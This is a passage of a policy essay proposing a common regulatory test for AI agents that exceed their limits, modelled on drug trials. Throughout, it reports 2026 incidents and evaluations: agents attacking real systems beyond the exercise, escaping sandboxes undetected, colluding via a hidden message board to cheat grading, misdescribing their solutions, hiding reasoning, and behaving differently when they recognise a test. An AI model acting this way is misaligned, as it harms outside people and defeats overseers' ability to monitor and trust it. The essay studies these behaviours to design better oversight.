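Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the EU already has the powers it needs. He told Soares that the AI Office instead lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. That is plausible for the EU, where the Commission had held its powers for only a few weeks. It would be odd to add more powers before finding out whether a developer would contest a fine for inadequate testing. The argument does not apply to Britain or the United States, whose institutes have some technical expertise but no power to compel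 developers.

A serious objection to copying drug approval is that AI regulators have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The FDA can refuse a drug because it has a workable idea of what adequate evidence looks like, but an AI regulator's refusals could be arbitrary. Delay would also keep useful models from people who might benefit, much as the diabetes trials may have kept some drugs from patients. A long approval process would also suit large companies better than small ones, although a threshold of 10^25 operations already exempts most small developers.

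A regulator with compulsory powers might also learn less in some ways. Companies now give the British and American institutes early access partly because the institutes can't use the results against them. If a bad result could stop a release, a developer might hand over only what the law required. Drug regulation suggests that this loss is bearable, because a sponsor that withholds data risks its approval. The loss would be worse for a regulator that could demand documents but couldn't impose a serious penalty.

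The power to order a particular test is easier to defend than the power to approve every model. A regulator that orders a test needs a good question and a reason for asking it, but not a complete standard of safety. The conditions that Congress set on the FDA's power to order trials after approval would also suit AI. An AI version could allow the regulator to rely on incidents at other companies, which Article 90 does not clearly do. It would also need to cover models that a developer uses only internally. And it would need to make the developer pay for the test, because otherwise a few dozen officials would have to test every company's models themselves.

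## Designing a test for a whole class of AI models

A regulator that could require a safety test from every AI developer would still need a useful test. In 2026, several AI agents acted outside limits set by the people running them, such as which computers the agents could use. These incidents suggest one candidate, a class-wide test of how often each model exceeds such limits, under conditions similar enough to compare models from different developers.

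### Evidence from several developers

The most detailed account of a single incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored. These numbers do not give a failure rate, because the investigators began with an incident and studied the agents involved in it, a weakness that doctors' reports of torsade shared.

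Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real outside systems. It found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then scanned a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

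Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the models, tasks and opportunities all differed, so neither figure would be much use for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

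The institute then put several developers' models through the same scenarios, as a class-wide test would. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. In each, the agent was given a permitted target and told that earlier attempts had failed. The investigators counted the runs in which the agent tried to complete an attack on someone outside the exercise. They simulated every outside service, so nobody could be harmed.

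| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted an attack outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's own test of a related behaviour also found Mythos 5 far worse than Opus 5.5, though the percentages differed between the two tests. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. The November 2026 results were 39 per cent for Mythos 5, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for the new Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug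 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

Google's published evidence is harder to compare. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Sabotaging a monitor, gaming a grade and leaving a sandbox may have related causes, but a regulator could not treat their rates as measures of the same behavior.

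### A shared cause or similar symptoms

Part of the pattern comes from the tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an incident in a third party's cybersecurity test of a Meta model. UK AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's incident as one of several across the sector, in differing circumstances.

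Faulty tests let the agents reach real targets but don't explain why they attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the attacks by replaying the British incident with simulated tools. They added facts to the model's notes showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such additions, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the attack would harm a real person. When it was also explicitly instructed not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued in situations where their answers acknowledged the harm.

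Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training caused this. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue, such as that the target is simulated. This fits METR's finding that OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to improve their chances of being marked successful. But the investigators had no detailed information about how any company trained its models, and they call their evidence indirect. The evidence for a cause common to both developers also weakened when the investigators asked only whether the target was a real person. They then found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models, all made by Anthropic.

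Models from several developers show similar symptoms, with a plausible shared cause that nobody has demonstrated. Drug regulators faced a similar situation with torsade in 1990, when they had several suspect drugs and did not know about the hERG channel. They had enough evidence to investigate every similar drug, but not enough to identify which feature made a drug dangerous. A developer could test the training hypothesis by training two copies of a small model, one with a heavier reward for finishing tasks, and comparing how often each exceeds its limits. If the heavier reward reliably made the problem worse, regulators could ask companies about that reward as well as their models' behavior.

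### Which models to test

A regulator could draw the boundary in at least four ways.

| Boundary | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Applies before any harm, and the EU and California already use it | Does not separate safe models from unsafe ones |
| Measured capability | Leaves out models that could do little damage | Needs a test of its own, in which a developer may prefer a low score |
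| Shared training method | Follows the cause, if training is the cause | The cause is unproven and companies keep their methods secret |
| Type of use | Covers agents, which can act, and leaves out systems that only answer questions | Customers can use one model for both |

Training compute is a poor predictor of this behaviour. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same developer and have consecutive version numbers, yet one attempted an attack in 60 per cent of runs and the other in 0.3 per cent. But if a test is cheap, the rule for which products must undergo it need not predict which will fail, and E14's rule does not.

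There is some evidence for defining the class by capability. Järviniemi and colleagues found that attack rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and again from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. When the models gave reasons for stopping, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the others mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may therefore mean that it was unable to attack, and a more capable successor with the same tendencies might attack. However, Anthropic's later models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, so capability alone does not determine the rate.

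Defining the class by type of use fits the harm best, because a system needs tools and access to other computers before it can break into anything. The definition would have to include a developer's own testing, since the main incidents happened during tests and a rule limited to agents on the market would not have covered them.

As with drugs, which models belong to the class can depend on the cost of the test. A regulator could require a short test of every model that exceeds a compute threshold and can operate as an agent. Models that fail it, or that are highly capable at cybersecurity, would then undergo the larger comparisons described below. If researchers establish the cause of the harm, shared training methods could replace some of these criteria.

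### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval would fit the most advanced AI models badly if regulators applied it simplistically. Three of their objections are also relevant to a class-wide test.

The regulated product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule at a stated dose, but an AI product combines a model with filters, instructions and tools, any of which the developer can change overnight. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see the full range of behaviour, so their rates describe the models rather than the products most customers use. A regulator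 could require results both with and without filters. The filtered results matter for the public, and the unfiltered ones matter for internal use and for anyone who gets past the filters.

Carpenter and Ezell also think the harms of AI are deeply uncertain, meaning nobody can list the possible outcomes and give each a sensible probability. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against testing for one behaviour that has already occurred. The FDA could not have listed every way a diabetes drug might hurt people, but it still got a useful answer about heart attacks.

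Their third objection, that risk may spread from one agent to another, is the hardest to answer with tools borrowed from medicine. One volunteer's heart rhythm cannot affect another's. But in the OpenAI incident, one agent set up the message board, more than 50 were posting on it within a few hours, and the agents there passed methods to one another. A test that runs each agent alone could miss this entirely. Regulators would also have to test groups of agents and count each group as one observation, which makes the test much more expensive.

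Carpenter and Ezell expect better evaluation methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to make some of these problems easier to solve. Requiring a single test, without requiring approval, would be one way to get that experience.

### What counts as a failure

The tests so far have measured different things. In one part of the British institute's December 2026 work, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. Earlier models had managed less than 15 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six.

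That result shows what the model can do when told to, but the candidate test would measure what it does without being told, which is closer to what happened in the incidents. A regulator needs both measurements, because a model that rarely tries but nearly always succeeds may be more dangerous than one that often tries and fails.

A milder behaviour could stand in for the attack and give the test more events to count, as QT prolongation stands in for torsade. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the path to an attack into stages. In 27 per cent of runs, Opus 4.8 reached a stage that had effects outside the exercise, but it attempted the attack in only 8 per cent. Counting the earlier stage would give more than three times as many failures. However, the earlier stage may predict the attack less well for some models than for others. Every model they tested often looked into an outside target,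 including the two that never attempted an attack.

Severity also needs a definition before testing starts. When a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment, Anthropic rated the event as low severity. Another developer might rate the same event differently, and the rating could decide whether a model passes.

### How many runs the test needs

Two calculations show the size of the problem. Both are illustrations, with limits that no regulator has adopted.

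If a model's failure rate must be below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 independent runs with no failures to establish this with 95 per cent confidence. The number comes from dividing three by the rate, a rule also used for rare drug harms.

This simple rule would often reject fairly safe models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent would complete 300 runs without a failure only 41 per cent of the time. If the test instead used 1,200 runs and allowed up to six failures, it would still rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, and the same model would pass about 93 per cent of the time.

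A regulator might instead compare a new model with a reference model whose risk it already accepts. Suppose the new model must not fail more than 1.5 times as often as the reference model. Under the event-count formula that diabetes sponsors used, the test would need 256 failures in total to have a 90 per cent chance of passing the new model if the two are equally safe. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, that would take about 8,500 runs, half on each model, which is more than twice as many as the institute ran for all eight models in its comparison. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, it would take about 85,000 runs.

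Small tests can identify a very bad model but can't rank good ones. With 300 runs each, Mythos 5 would fail about 117 times, based on Anthropic's figure of 39 per cent, while Mythos 5.2 would fail about 9 times and Opus 5.5 about 10 times. The ratio of Mythos 5.2's failures to Opus 5.5's has an upper limit of about 2.2, so Mythos 5.2 could still fail twice as often as Opus 5.5.

If developers compared each release with the one before, a model with a failure rate 10 per cent higher than its predecessor's would pass about 70 per cent of the time. Seven such increases in a row would nearly double the failure rate. The regulator should therefore keep the same reference model for several years and require its developer to preserve it.

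Judging errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless run in 200, a test of 1,200 runs would record six false failures, the most the test allows. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, although it was also one of the models under test. In a compulsory test, people with no stake in the result should check every flagged run and a sample of the rest, as the independent committees did for heart attacks.

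### Why runs are not like patients

Both calculations assume that each run is an independent observation. Patients in a trial come close to this, because each has a different body and one person's heart attack is little evidence that the next person will have one. Runs of a model, however, all use the same trained system and differ only in the scenario and in some randomness in how the model generates its output.

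Opus 5.5 shows how much this matters. It made no attempts in 300 runs, which looks like a rate below 1 per cent. But those were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this with:

effective runs = runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlations in the table are invented.

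| Correlation | Effective runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Each extra repeat of a scenario adds less information than the one before. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, running 100 scenarios ten times each would be worth only about 182 independent runs, and no number of repeats would raise that above 200. A developer could cheaply produce thousands of runs and learn little more, so the regulator should set a minimum number of different scenarios.

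The scenarios also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. A drug trial can enrol people with the disease, but nobody has a complete list of the tasks agents will face to sample from. If one unusual situation always makes a model misbehave and the test leaves it out, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be zero. After release, every copy of the model that encounters this situation may fail in the same way, whereas a drug side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 harms people one at a time.

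### A model known to misbehave as the positive control

A low failure rate may only mean that the scenarios were unlikely to make any model misbehave, or that the judges missed what happened. QT studies guard against the same problem by including moxifloxacin, a drug known to prolong the QT interval, as a positive control. For AI, the positive control would be a model known to exceed its limits, tested in the same scenarios by judges who do not know which model they are assessing.

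Mythos 5 is an obvious candidate for a positive control, but it misbehaves too often. Finding a problem that occurs in 60 per cent of runs is little evidence that a test could find one that occurs in 1 per cent. Moxifloxacin is a useful control in drug trials because its effect is close to the size that regulators worry about. Developers could mix a small share of Mythos 5's transcripts with those of a harmless model and see whether the judges pick them out. Researchers could also train a model to misbehave at a known low rate.

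Neither method would show that the test works on a model that is better at spotting tests. If an older model attacks readily in a simulation, that shows only that the scenario can prompt an attack from an older model. The ideal control would recognise tests as well as the new model does and misbehave anyway, but such a model is hard to obtain deliberately.

The control also has to be safe to run. The British institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its incident. It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of them in about October. A common test that required every developer to run a badly behaved model would need at least those precautions at each developer.

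### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test can change the behaviour under study, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial who guesses that a capsule contains placebo can't shorten their own QT interval. Newer models recognise tests more often than older ones.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's December report, covers how well monitors can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The researchers found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) bases this conclusion on tests the institute ran before models' release. 凤凰网 reports that in one of them, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

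To see how recognising a test can affect its result, suppose a model exceeds its limits in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests.

| Share of test runs that the model recognises | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 45% | 6.0% |
| 96% | 1.4% |

If a developer's next model were just as dangerous in real use but recognised nearly every test, its measured rate would fall by about six-sevenths. The last row may make the real figures for Mythos 5.2 look worse than they are, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is.

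Something like this may explain part of Anthropic's improvement. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

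A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because peralice did the work in a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison. peralice also assumed at first that the judges had wrongly flagged some runs, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions.

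The bias can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent attack rate difficult to interpret. The rate is still a bad sign, because models in the real incidents also wrongly concluded that their targets were simulated. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

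A regulator could exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested, but this depends on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that recent models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do so over very long texts. Google's October report describes a training penalty for taking shortcuts that was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer that trained a model not to mention tests might get a similar result.

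Anthropic has also used interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. By this method, such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, and regulators could address it by requiring every developer to run matched scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test. If a model behaved very differently in the two versions, a good result would be invalid, as it is when a positive control fails.

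### How long a result lasts

A thorough QT study remains informative for as long as a company sells the drug at similar doses. Test results for AI models go out of date much faster. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026, followed it with 5.1, and had released 5.2 by 11 November. A regulator that published the 60 per cent figure for Mythos 5 that autumn would have been describing a model Anthropic had already replaced. The next release can also be worse. In the same test, the rate rose from zero to 7 to 32 per cent over three OpenAI models.

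A yearly test would miss some models altogether, while a test with thousands of runs for every small update would be wasteful. Drug regulators face a mild version of this problem when a new dose or route of administration brings an approved drug back under E14. An AI rule could ask for the full test after a new training run and a few hundred runs after a change to safeguards or tools. Developers would have an incentive to describe big changes as small ones, so a short test whose result clearly differed from the last full test could trigger another full one.

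The scenarios also become less useful once developers have seen them, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and those models will recognise them. The institute's automated method of writing scenarios could supply new ones for each round, but these may be easier or harder than the old ones, so every round would need to test the reference model again.

### A common test or a safety case from each developer

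The main alternative is a safety case, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that its own system is acceptably safe in the way it will be used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to this. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

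Supporters of safety cases can argue that a common test measures a narrow behaviour in artificial scenarios, while real safety depends on safeguards that differ between companies. One company may rely on monitoring and another on limiting what agents can access. A safety case can cover all of these safeguards, and it is not invalidated when a model recognises one test. It can also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic's report lists test recognition among its limitations, which a single pass mark could not convey.

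The problem is that the developer chooses the claims, the evidence and often the reviewer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone, without the fuller access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a regulator could not count on the same outcome with every company.

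The best argument for a common test is the eight-model comparison, which put Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on one scale and found rates from zero to 60 per cent. Separate safety cases might never have revealed that difference. A common test would also cover developers unwilling to write a careful safety case. But companies will learn to pass a fixed test, and governments and customers may take a pass as proof of safety.

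Two papers describe intermediate proposals. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that every frontier developer regularly publish a few specified indicators of how well outsiders can follow its models' reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who check whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaviour. Disclosure is cheap and allows comparison but depends on the company's own measurements. Embedded evaluators can see more, but their results would be harder to compare across companies.

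A regulator could combine the approaches by requiring each safety case to include the common test's result and to explain any failure. A high failure rate is good reason to demand changes or more evidence, even if the model's reasoning described the setting as simulated. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model may have passed by recognizing the test. Unlike a sponsor with a negative QT study, an AI developer with a good result should keep monitoring as closely as before.
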